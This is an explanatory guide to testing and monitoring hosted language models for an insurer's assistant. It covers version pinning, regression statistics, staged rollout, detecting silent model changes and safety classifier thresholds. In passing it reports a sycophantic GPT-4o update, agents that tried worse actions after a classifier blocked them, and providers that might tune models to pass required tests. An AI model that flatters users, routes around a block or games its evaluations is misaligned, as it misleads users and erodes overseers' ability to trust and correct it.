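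Prompts are easy to overlook because anyone can edit them. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, treats prompts as specifications of behaviour that a team should keep under version control and retest whenever the model changes. The team should also keep its prompts and test cases in its own files. OpenAI, for example, scheduled both its stored-prompt feature and its evaluation dashboard for shutdown on 30 November 2026, so customers who relied on them had to move.

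Sometimes the old settings or tool names don't work with the new version. Many teams used to get steadier answers by lowering the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of words is. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's recent models reject any non-default temperature, and the October 2026 version of its API rejects the setting altogether. Google deprecated the same setting in July. When Google replaced its Antigravity coding agent in September 2026, it also renamed most of the built-in tools and their parameters. Customers who ran those tools on their own machines had 18 days to adapt before the old version shut down.

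*Your Model Is a Dependency* (Soto Valero, 2026) argues that users can pin a model's name but not the computation behind it. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the weights behind a model ID stay fixed, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change and occasionally cause small differences in behaviour. For models on its own servers, the insurer controls these parts of the system as well as the weights.

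### How long a pin lasts

A pin on a hosted model holds only until the supplier retires the version. The three largest American suppliers handle names and retirement differently.

| Supplier | Name that stays on one version | Name that can move | Notice before retirement | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dated, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 | Undated, such as gpt-5 | At least 6 months; 3 for specialised models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Rejected |
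| Anthropic | Every full model ID, dated or not | Short names of models before the 4.6 generation | At least 60 days | Rejected |
| Google (Gemini API) | Numbered, such as gemini-3.8-flash | "Latest" names, such as gemini-flash-latest | Varies; 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro | In several recent cases, answered by another model |

An engineer who learns one supplier's naming rules can misread another's. At Anthropic, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias, but "claude-sonnet-4-6", which has the same format, is a snapshot.

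OpenAI often retires an alias, the undated name for a model, on the same day as the dated snapshot. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether moving from a dated GPT-5 mini snapshot to the alias would be a safe way to migrate. It wouldn't, because OpenAI lists both for shutdown on 11 December 2026. A reply in the thread quoted OpenAI's table as recommending GPT-5.5 to replace GPT-5. The table now recommends gpt-6.1-sol, so a customer who started testing early may have tested a model that is no longer the recommended replacement.

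OpenAI also gave three months' notice that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and published no reason. A fine-tune is retired with its base model, and on 6 January OpenAI will stop even existing customers from creating new fine-tuning jobs through its self-serve platform. A company with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will therefore lose the ability to train a replacement there eight days before it loses the model. The insurer's worst-case timetable for a new fine-tune, with one failed attempt at the adapter, was 14 weeks, six days longer than OpenAI's 92-day notice.

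On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, giving exactly the 60-day minimum notice. It also publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each active model. These dates don't apply to customers who use the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, which set their own schedules.

Google now redirects requests for some retired Gemini API models to newer models. In late 2025, its *Gemini deprecations* defined a shutdown as turning the model off completely. But since 8 October 2026, when gemini-3.7-flash had been on general release for eight weeks, Google has sent requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash. Google said on 18 September that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's changelog, shows that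 Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2 November and began routing its requests to gemini-3.8-flash on 1 December. On Google Cloud, however, Google's *model versions* tells customers to expect an error when they request a retired model.

Automatic routing keeps an application running, so for a recipe app it is probably better than an error. For the insurer's backup it is worse, because the software can catch an error and pass the member to a human, whereas a routed request returns a fluent answer from a model the insurer never tested. If D worked this way, the insurer should program its software to stop using the old name on the day routing starts.

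Pinning therefore only postpones the decision. B's weights are a partial exception, because the insurer has a copy that doesn't expire. But the plan rules change every year, B will eventually stop fixing version 5, and the known errors in version 5 remain as long as the insurer keeps it.

### Better models that get worse at something

Chen, Zaharia and Zou provided the best-known evidence in 2023, when they compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of code answers that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, and accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

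Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, soon showed that the measures were flawed. The June version wrapped its code in formatting marks, so the raw text no longer ran, and the original researchers had not checked whether the code inside was correct. They had also tested only prime numbers. The model nearly always answered "prime" in March and "not prime" in June, so its ability to tell primes from other numbers may not have changed. The critics were right that the tests did not show a loss of ability, but a company whose software ran the model's output directly would still have had a broken product in June because of the formatting marks.

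Small changes in format also account for much of what Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) found in *Test Before You Deploy*. They sent 25 programming prompts by hand to seven Claude models through the web interface, three to five times each. Database and authentication code stayed stable from model to model, but results varied on tasks that required strictly formatted data. Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its output in unrequested objects, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed some item-processing tasks. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safety check the next. They take this as a hint of an unannounced change, but chance explains it about as well, since repeated runs of the same prompt often gave different results. The study, which they call exploratory, is too small to estimate any rates, and some of its comparisons are between a small model and a large one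 rather than between an old version and its successor.

The figures in *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) are much harder to dismiss. The paper tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the later GPT-5.3, on written answers and on 400 scenarios in which the model could call tools to move money, read health records or change file permissions.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
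| Written answers that failed | 17.0% | 9.4% |
| Scenarios with an unsafe tool call | 8.0% | 16.8% |

The first row compares the models on different sets of subjects, because GPT-5.2 returned too few usable answers on two of the six. On the four subjects that both models completed, the failure rates average about 15% for GPT-5.2 and 5% for GPT-5.3, so the real improvement was larger than the table shows. But unsafe tool calls doubled, and with 400 scenarios per model, this is very unlikely to be due to chance. A company that compared only written answers would have upgraded without knowing about this increase.

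A plausible reason for the reversal is that OpenAI designed GPT-5.3 for coding agents, so it may use tools more readily. Verma and colleagues work for the company that makes RAIL Guard, a product that checks a model's output, and they scored the written answers with their own system. That is a reason for caution about how well the product works, but they have no obvious motive to favour one OpenAI model over another. Even when RAIL Guard checked each tool call in advance, GPT-5.3 acted unsafely in 13.2% of scenarios.

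### Choosing the cases

Chishti and colleagues recommend that the customer write down what the model must do, group the tests by type of risk, and refuse any update that misses the threshold in any group. Their example is a coding assistant that must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format every output correctly and produce no security violations.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, give the reasoning in a compact form. They subtract an application's costs, including the expected cost of errors with a price, from the value it delivers. Severe harms stay out of that sum. For each such harm k, the operator sets a limit

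$$p_k \le \epsilon_k$$

where p is the probability of the harm per request and ε is the most that the operator will tolerate. Only systems within every limit go on to the comparison of value and cost. A version that saves the insurer $200,000 a year in staff time can't make up for a higher rate of telling people with chest pain to wait for approval.

The insurer can reuse the questions from its earlier test plan. It should add every error members have reported, starting with the knee scan, and a sample of real questions with the names removed. The prime-number episode suggests also including cases with each possible answer. If none of the scans in the test set had needed approval, B's faulty fine-tune would have scored close to 100%.

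Claims staff should mark the safety-critical cases before anyone sees the results, or people will be tempted to define the category to fit the cases the new version got right. The insurer also withholds some test cases from the engineers who edit the standing instructions. Those engineers have spent months adjusting the wording to suit version 5, which gives the old version an advantage. If they then use the test cases to adjust the wording for version 6, the new version will have the advantage instead.

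If another model scores the answers, the insurer has to pin that model as well and use it to score both versions of the assistant. Otherwise the new version could get lower scores only because the scoring model had become stricter.

### A paired comparison

The insurer runs versions 5 and 6 on the same 1,000 cases. Version 5 passes 940 with the current adapter, and version 6 passes 948 with an adapter retrained to fit it. All the figures are invented.

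| | Version 6 passes | Version 6 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Version 5 passes | 910 | 30 |
| Version 5 fails | 38 | 22 |

The eight-case gain conceals 68 changes. Thirty cases are *regressions*, which version 5 handled correctly and version 6 does not, and 38 are improvements. The 932 cases with the same result under both versions give no information about which is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 68 would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from half and half:

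$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-38)^2}{30+38} = \frac{64}{68} = 0.94$$

where b is the number of regressions and c the number of improvements. The result would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. At 0.94, equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time, so the test shows no overall difference.

That doesn't prove the versions are equal. A 95% confidence interval for the change in the pass rate runs from about −0.8 to +2.4 percentage points. The insurer should decide beforehand how large a drop in the pass rate it could accept. If it had chosen one percentage point, version 6 would be acceptable on this measure, because the interval excludes a drop that large.

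Claims staff marked 100 of the 1,000 cases as safety-critical. Among these, nine regressed and one improved. With so few changes the formula above is unreliable, but the exact probability is easy to work out. Ten tosses of a coin can fall in 1,024 ways. One of these has no heads and ten have exactly one, and the same number are equally lopsided in the other direction, so

$$p = \frac{2 \times (1 + 10)}{2^{10}} = \frac{22}{1024} = 0.021$$

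Equally good versions would produce so uneven a split only about 2% of the time. The insurer should hold the upgrade.

The remaining 900 cases contain 21 regressions and 37 improvements (χ² = 4.41, p ≈ 0.04). Version 6 is therefore probably better at ordinary questions and worse at dangerous ones, and the two effects nearly cancel in the total.

Testing five categories gives the insurer five chances of a false alarm. If the categories are independent, the chance of at least one at the 5% level is about 23%. The standard correction would require a p-value below 0.01, and 0.021 does not meet it. Vendor B could therefore fairly object to a claim that version 6 *is* worse on safety-critical cases. But the insurer only has to decide whether to wait. If the alarm is false, waiting means staying a few more weeks on a version that already works, while adopting a version with a real regression could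 hurt someone.

Somebody then has to read the nine failures. If, say, seven of them concern emergency treatment abroad, they probably share one cause. The p-value would then overstate the evidence, because the test assumes independent cases, but B would have a specific fault to repair. When B sends a corrected version, the insurer should test it on the original nine questions and on newly written ones about emergencies abroad, because B may have trained on the original nine.

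The insurer could also send safety-critical questions to version 5 and everything else to version 6. This would keep the gain, but it relies on software to identify which questions are critical, and the insurer would have to maintain two versions. Since the gain is only eight cases, waiting for B seems better.

### How many cases and how many runs

Small test sets can miss large regressions. If every changed result in a category is a regression, five regressions give a p-value of 0.0625 and six give 0.031. In a category of 20 cases, version 6 would therefore have to break six, or 30%, before the test could detect a difference at the 5% level. A set of 25 prompts spread over three categories, as in *Test Before You Deploy*, can reveal a fault but is too small to rule one out.

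For the whole set, the number of cases needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.8\,q}{d^2}$$

where q is the share of cases that change in either direction and d is the net loss that the insurer wants to detect. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the 5% level. In the example q is 6.8%, so detecting a loss of two points takes about 1,300 cases and detecting a loss of one point takes about 5,300. The insurer's 1,000 cases are enough for large problems only.

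The strength of the evidence from a zero-failure requirement also depends on the number of cases. If a model passes all n cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A model that passes 100 safety-critical questions could therefore still fail about 3% of the time. The insurer would need the model to pass 600 questions to lower that limit to 0.5%. More safety-critical cases are usually worth writing before more ordinary ones.

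The same model can also answer the same question differently on two occasions. Suppose that, on 300 of the 1,000 cases, each version is right 90% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 27 regressions (300 × 0.9 × 0.1) and about 27 improvements, so it could account for most of the 68 changes in the example. Because chance produces regressions and improvements equally often, it doesn't bias McNemar's test, but it makes real differences harder to detect. The insurer can measure this effect by running version 5 twice on the same cases and counting the results that change.

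Repeated runs reduce the problem. The insurer might run every case five times with each version and compare the averages case by case. Five runs of 100 questions still test only 100 questions, so they don't show how the model would answer others. For safety-critical cases an average is too lenient, and a single wrong answer in five should count as a failure. Even then, a model that gives a dangerous answer one time in ten will pass five runs 59% of the time and 20 runs 12% of the time. Chishti and colleagues leave open how many runs are enough. Customers can't reduce variation by lowering the temperature on models that no longer accept that setting, so they will need more runs than before.

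### Releasing to a few members first

No test set contains everything members will ask, so after version 6.1 passes, the insurer can first run it on copies of live questions without showing anyone the answers. The insurer can then give the new version to perhaps 5% of members and raise the share in steps, keeping each conversation on a single version.

The size of the first step determines which faults the insurer can expect to find, and how soon. If the assistant handles 4,000 conversations a day, a 5% step sends 200 of them to the new version. A fault that affects one conversation in 500 has a 95% chance of occurring at least once in the first 1,500 conversations, which take about a week at 5% and more than five weeks at 1%. Someone still has to notice the fault, and a member who is wrongly told that her scan needs no approval has no reason to complain until the bill arrives. Staff should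 therefore read a sample of the new version's answers each day, with extra attention to the critical topics.

OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows how a bad version can pass a staged approval process. The update did well in the company's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it on 25 April. The new version was strikingly sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed bad decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

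In a post-mortem that May, OpenAI said that none of its release tests had measured sycophancy. It had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened other signals that had limited the flattery. The live comparison couldn't reveal the fault because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery. OpenAI said it would treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if the metrics look good.

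The insurer could easily repeat this mistake, because members would rate the answer "No approval needed" highly. During a staged release, the insurer should watch for wrong approvals, complaints and calls to human staff, and treat satisfaction scores as secondary. If experienced claims staff say that the new answers seem wrong, that is enough reason to pause the release, even if no one can quantify the problem yet.

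Before the release begins, the insurer sets the conditions for returning to the old version, for instance two confirmed wrong answers about emergency care, and names the manager who can order the return. The whole set of pinned parts must be restored together, since the adapter trained for version 6 doesn't fit version 5. The old set should stay loaded on a few servers until the new version has been through at least one full billing cycle.

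A customer can't return to a hosted model after the provider retires it. If provider D gives 60 days' notice and the insurer spends 50 of them testing the replacement, it has ten days left in which it can still switch back. The insurer should start testing when the retirement is announced, and keep a second tested model or a queue for human handling ready in case the replacement fails.

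## Detecting changes made under an unchanged model name

The insurer could test version 6 of B's fine-tune before using it because B announced the release. But Provider D can change how its hosted model behaves without announcing it, and the insurer's software will keep requesting the snapshot of 15 September 2026. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer versioned names, but none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model served under a name is the one in the published safety tests.

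### What can change behind a fixed name

D's answers can change even if D never changes the weights, because they also depend on the software and hardware that run the weights. A provider can save money by running the weights at lower numerical precision. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI states the precision for each model. A provider may also move requests to different chips, rewrite the code that picks each word, or send some requests to a different group of servers.

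Hidden instructions can change too. In 2025, altered instructions reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, three times. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of these changes on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Sometimes the provider replaces the weights. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months, although that name was an alias and DeepSeek published the changes.

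Detecting a change made under an unchanged model name is a statistical problem. A customer can't do it by comparing two answers to the same question, because answers vary even when the model hasn't changed. They can vary even when words aren't chosen at random, because servers process many customers' requests together and the mix slightly affects the rounding in the calculations.

### Anthropic's faults of August 2025

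The best-documented case is in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025). Three overlapping faults in the company's infrastructure had made its Claude models worse for several weeks.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Routing was "sticky", so if a user's first message went to the wrong server, their follow-up messages probably would too.

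The second fault, a misconfiguration on 25 August, occasionally made the model produce text that should have been very unlikely, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The third came from new code for choosing words, which exposed a compiler bug. Some calculations ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, and the system sometimes dropped the most probable word. An earlier workaround had masked the bug, but engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause.

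Anthropic's own tests missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the load-balancing change. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't verify that, but the technical detail in its account makes accidental faults a convincing explanation.

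Customers monitoring from outside would also have had trouble detecting the problem. In early August, a customer who sent ten separate test requests an hour would have had about an 8% chance each hour of reaching a wrong server at least once, rising to 83% in the worst hour. Even then, one odd answer in ten may not shift the average enough to trigger an alert. The detection methods below work best when a change affects every request.

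### Comparing samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from a reference and one from the service under test. The insurer has no copy of D's weights, but it can use the answers it saved when it approved the snapshot as the reference.

The test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. It averages this count over pairs of reference answers (k_RR), pairs of new answers (k_NN) and mixed pairs (k_RN), and combines the averages into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

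$$\text{MMD} = k_{RR} + k_{NN} - 2k_{RN}$$

If nothing has changed, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. Suppose reference answers match each other at 12 positions on average, new answers match each other at 14, and mixed pairs match at 9. The distance is then 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. Repeatedly shuffling the answers between the two collections shows how often chance alone would produce a distance at least that large.

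With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected lower precision or a hidden watermark with a median success rate of 77.4% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from full-precision ones. It always detected a swap for a different model, except between closely related Llama models, where it succeeded about three times in four.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services running four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than $1. Answers from one service, run by Perplexity, differed from the original Llama model's about as much as GPT-3.5's did. They seem to have been less varied, but not necessarily worse. Together AI's services all passed. The paper discloses that Liang, one of its authors, co-founded that company,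 and says that the researchers shared nothing with any provider before publication.

A customer with its own copy of the weights can also use a test by Zhu and colleagues, described in *DiFR* (2025), that checks how that copy would have ranked the word the service chose. Over many prompts, these ranks should be evenly spread if the two models are the same. The insurer could use this test if it paid a hosting company to run B's fine-tune, but not for D's model.

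### Tracking the model's probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token a probability before choosing one. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, known as *logprobs*. These contain much more information than the chosen token, since a probability can fall from 62% to 60% without changing the answer.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logprobs. They repeat this ten times for the reference and ten times for the later check. Their statistic is the average difference

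$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i - \bar{b}_i\right|$$

where n is the number of different tokens that appear, and ā_i and b̄_i are the mean logprobs of token i in the two samples. Shuffling gives the p-value again. The letter "x" works because fine-tuning or lower precision usually changes nearly all the weights, which slightly shifts the probabilities even for a meaningless prompt.

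To compare methods, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models. They measured each method by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one (0.5 is no better than guessing). Logprob tracking had an AUC of 0.915, against 0.670 for model equality testing, and could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA training was much harder to detect because one step moved the weights about 3,000 times less.

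Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 live services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The 37 changes remain unconfirmed, and at least one looks trivial because the returned text changed but the probabilities didn't.

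### Prompts with a tied answer

Most services don't return logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026), by much the same team, presents a method that needs only the model's answers.

One detection method uses prompts for which the two most probable first tokens of the answer are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero the model should always choose the most probable token, but in a near-tie, tiny rounding differences determine which one it picks, so the answer varies between runs. Even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, after which the model gives the same answer every time.

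To find such prompts, the customer sends many very short inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then records 50 answers to each of five tied prompts. A later check needs only three answers to each, and the statistic is the average difference between the old and new answer frequencies. An unchanged two-way tie will produce three identical answers a quarter of the time, but the chance that this happens on all five prompts is only 1 in 1,024.

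The method scored an AUC of 0.90, and 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. In a trial that checked 53 live services once a day for 23 days, it found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January, the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model about twice the size.

| Method | What the service must allow | Hourly checks for a year | AUC |
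|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Ordinary text answers | $146 | 0.67 |
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs for the first token | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Tied prompts | Temperature near zero and a visible first token | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The costs are based on OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. The last AUC comes from a larger set of models and changes than the other two. The inventors of the two cheaper methods also designed the benchmark.

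The access requirements rule out many services. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned logprobs. The researchers found tied prompts on 78% of the 131 services tested in 2026, but they had excluded services costing more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, which leaves out most of the strongest models. The method also fails when a service hides the model's reasoning, because the first token isn't visible. Anthropic's recent models reject a temperature of zero, so the method can't run on them as designed.

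If D's service has the same limits and returns no logprobs, the insurer can only compare whole answers. It can easily afford to, since hourly checks cost $146 a year and daily ones about $6. The cheaper methods matter more to researchers who monitor hundreds of services. For a company that depends on one service, the bigger problem is that comparing whole answers is less sensitive.

Contract terms may be another obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking, but only Cohere does so explicitly. The other five forbid using the service to develop competing products, which might cover some benchmarking but probably not an insurer's tests of its own supplier. The insurer should still get written permission.

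### A swapped model and a drifting one

Identifying which model is answering is a different task from noticing that the same model has changed. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) cites a tool that can tell 42 model versions apart with eight questions, at over 95% accuracy. Such a tool is useful if D might secretly substitute a cheaper model. To be reliable, it has to ignore small variations within each model, which a customer looking for drift needs to see. Logprob tracking and tied prompts detect both substitution and drift but can't tell them apart.

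*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, which were openly different, so it did not examine an undisclosed change. The revised paper added composite numbers to the primes in its test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%.

Ristea and Mavroudis looked for drift in a code that OpenAI returned with each response to identify the server configuration. Over two months in spring 2026, they collected 69,600 of these codes, always with the same prompt and settings. Four dated model snapshots each returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of a snapshot's responses. Ristea and Mavroudis rightly conclude that the codes can't serve as a stable reference.

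The answers did not necessarily change 163 times, and most of these configuration changes were probably harmless. In 2025, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 19 OpenAI services for a combined 6.9 years and found no changes. One of those services was the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which returned 129 codes in the later study. The comparison is limited because the two studies covered different periods and the monitoring could detect only fairly large shifts. OpenAI has since marked the code as deprecated, and its newer interface omits it.

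A stronger solution is *attestation*, in which the provider runs the model inside protected hardware that signs each answer together with a record of the exact weights and settings. This would establish which configuration produced each answer, but it needs the provider's cooperation and substantial engineering that doesn't yet exist at commercial scale. It would also flag harmless changes, so customers would still need to find out which changes affect them.

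### How many alarms to expect

Suppose the insurer checks D's model every hour and raises an alarm whenever p is below 0.01. A 30-day month has 720 checks, so an unchanged model will produce

$$720 \times 0.01 = 7.2$$

false alarms a month. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found 0.86 changes per service per year, or about 0.07 a month. At those rates the insurer would investigate roughly a hundred false alarms for every real change, and its staff would stop looking long before then.

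To keep the chance of any false alarm in a month at 1%, the threshold α for a single check must satisfy

$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^{720} = 0.01, \qquad \alpha \approx \frac{0.01}{720} \approx 0.000014$$

Ten samples on each side can barely produce a p-value that small. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 samples into two groups of ten, and swapping the groups gives the same statistic, so the lowest possible value is 2/184,756, or about 0.000011. A change would trigger an alarm only if the before-and-after grouping separated the samples more clearly than any other division. The insurer needs more samples per check or fewer checks. Checking once a day would raise the threshold to about 0.0003.

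The insurer could also wait for three checks in a row with p below 0.01. If the checks were independent, this rule would cause a false alarm in fewer than one month in a thousand. But they all use the same stored reference. If the insurer collected it during an unusual hour, false alarms could continue all day, so it should collect the reference over several days.

For their live monitoring, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used a much stricter rule. They compared neighbouring 24-hour periods and reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. This rule keeps false alarms rare but misses small changes. A monitor with thresholds like these is therefore unlikely to detect a single step of fine-tuning, as was possible in the laboratory.

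### When a detected change matters

An alarm about the letter "x" doesn't show whether members are getting worse advice. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports a change that plainly would matter. The study used long conversations in which a simulated user drifts into delusions or conspiracy theories. In August 2025, the model behind the name "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as suggesting professional help. In early October, the ratio had reversed.

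This comparison used only 14 opening prompts, with another model as the grader, and its August results came from an earlier project, SpiralBench. But a GPT-4o alias tested the same way gave roughly the same results both times, so the testing is less likely to have caused the reversal. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that safety testing is practically useless if the deployed model can change so much while its version stays the same. However, OpenAI describes this model name as pointing to whichever snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so the version may well have changed. The finding is a strong argument against relying on an alias, but it is little evidence that dated snapshots change.

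In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tries to measure changes in a model's disposition with known precision. The paper defines *disposition* as a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction. Two of its three question sets contain 30 questions each, with six wordings per question, and the third contains 35 harmful requests. A separate model classifies the answers.

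Kaplan first checked for false alarms by sampling each of 40 model configurations twice, so any difference between the two samples had to be noise. On the questions about self-interest, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. The smallest shift that the self-interest test could reliably detect was between about 3 and 11 percentage points, depending on the model and settings. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many questions.

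Kaplan then trained models on medical advice with a known share of harmful answers. When 75% of the advice was harmful, Qwen3.5-9B did about as well on the self-interest questions as a version trained only on correct advice, provided it could reason before answering. With reasoning switched off, it gave acceptable answers 30 percentage points less often. A provider that shortened the reasoning to save money could therefore expose a fault that earlier tests had missed, without changing the weights. Customers should test with reasoning on and off where the service allows it.

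The study covers two small open models and drift that Kaplan induced on purpose, so it can't show how often commercial models drift. Scores for the same unmodified model also varied by up to 3 points between servers, so a small apparent drift may come only from the hosting.

The insurer can use its own approval questions in the same way, with the noise check and tolerance it already applies to upgrades. When the hourly monitor raises an alarm, the software repeats the check with new samples and then runs the approval questions. If the scores stay within the tolerance, the insurer records the date and keeps using the model. If they fall by more than that, it sends backup requests to human staff and asks D for an explanation. It should also run the questions every week, even without an alarm, because a fault in 1% of requests may never trigger one.

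### What suppliers could reasonably announce

Suppliers have good reasons to make some changes without warning. When users find a way around a model's safeguards, advance notice of the repair would mostly help attackers. A 30-day notice period would also have delayed Anthropic's removal of its faulty code. Other changes, such as new chips and better serving software, make models faster and cheaper. If providers had to announce every server configuration individually, customers would get several notices a day and stop reading them.

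Abraham and Bucknall propose that a provider's duties depend on the type of change. A large shift in capabilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, and a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. Providers would have a fixed period in which to log changes to components such as the hidden instructions, a classifier or the routing. Their thresholds are illustrative, and they admit that providers might tune models to pass whatever test the rules use.

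D could accept terms like these without losing much freedom. New weights would always get a new snapshot name. Urgent repairs would get the same exception as in vendor C's contract, and D could keep details that would help an attacker out of the log. For efficiency changes, D would compare answers to a fixed set of questions before and after the change, and give advance notice only if the difference exceeded an agreed limit. Some companies already have the technology for stricter guarantees. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available.

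The log should also include routine changes. Anthropic considered its load-balancing change of 29 August routine and wouldn't have warned customers about it. But a customer who saw a jump in complaints that day could have found the change in a dated log and asked about it the same afternoon.

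## Depending on separate safety classifiers

Checks for silent changes in a hosted model examine the text the model writes. Vendor C's classifier writes none of the assistant's answers, but it filters which questions reach the main model and which answers reach the member. If C retrains the classifier overnight, the assistant may start refusing questions about insulin, even though the insurer's weights and D's snapshot haven't changed.

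### Before, during and after the answer

An *input* classifier scores a request before it reaches the main model. This saves money because a blocked request never uses the larger model, but the classifier has to predict what the answer would contain. "How many of these tablets does my plan cover per month?" reads the same whether it comes from a careful patient or from someone planning an overdose. An *output* classifier scores the finished answer, usually together with the question. It has more information, but the member has to wait for the whole answer.

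A classifier can also run while the text appears on the screen and stop the model midway. This removes the wait, but a partial answer can mislead. If the assistant stops after "Your plan covers this scan", the member never reads "only with prior approval". Anthropic's developer documentation tells customers to discard any partial text after a refusal. But if a customer streams answers and has set up a fallback model, that model continues from the partial text, so two models write one answer. Without streaming, the fallback model starts from the beginning.

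An assistant that can send emails or move money needs a check before each action, because these actions can't be undone. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) ran an agent on 389 tasks with and without a safety classifier doing this check. The classifier stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when it was on. A blocked agent tries something else, which is sometimes worse, and scoring the classifier on stored requests can't reveal this.

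### From a score to a block

A classifier typically gives each text a score s, and somebody chooses a threshold θ. The software blocks the text if s ≥ θ. Two error rates follow from that choice:

$$\text{miss rate} = P(s < \theta \mid \text{harmful}), \qquad \text{false positive rate} = P(s \ge \theta \mid \text{harmless})$$

Lowering a classifier's blocking threshold reduces the share of harmful requests it misses but increases the share of harmless requests it blocks. Customers therefore can't judge a classifier if the supplier advertises only that it "catches 99% of harmful requests", because they also need to know how many harmless requests it blocks.

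Ray wants developers to report both error rates at the threshold they use, rather than a general score such as the AUC (here, the chance that a harmful text scores higher than a harmless one). One model in Ray's tests, Gemma-2-9B, had a respectable AUC of 0.81. When Ray set its threshold to keep the miss rate below 10%, the model blocked 78% of the harmless instructions, and a 5% target made it block everything. The test had only 132 instructions, so the exact figures mean little, but they show that adjusting the threshold can't fix a classifier that separates harmful from harmless text poorly.

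Some suppliers deliberately err towards blocking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through.

### What a stricter version costs

Suppose C's customers together send it a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. C replaces version 1 of its classifier with a stricter version 2.

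| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95% | 99% |
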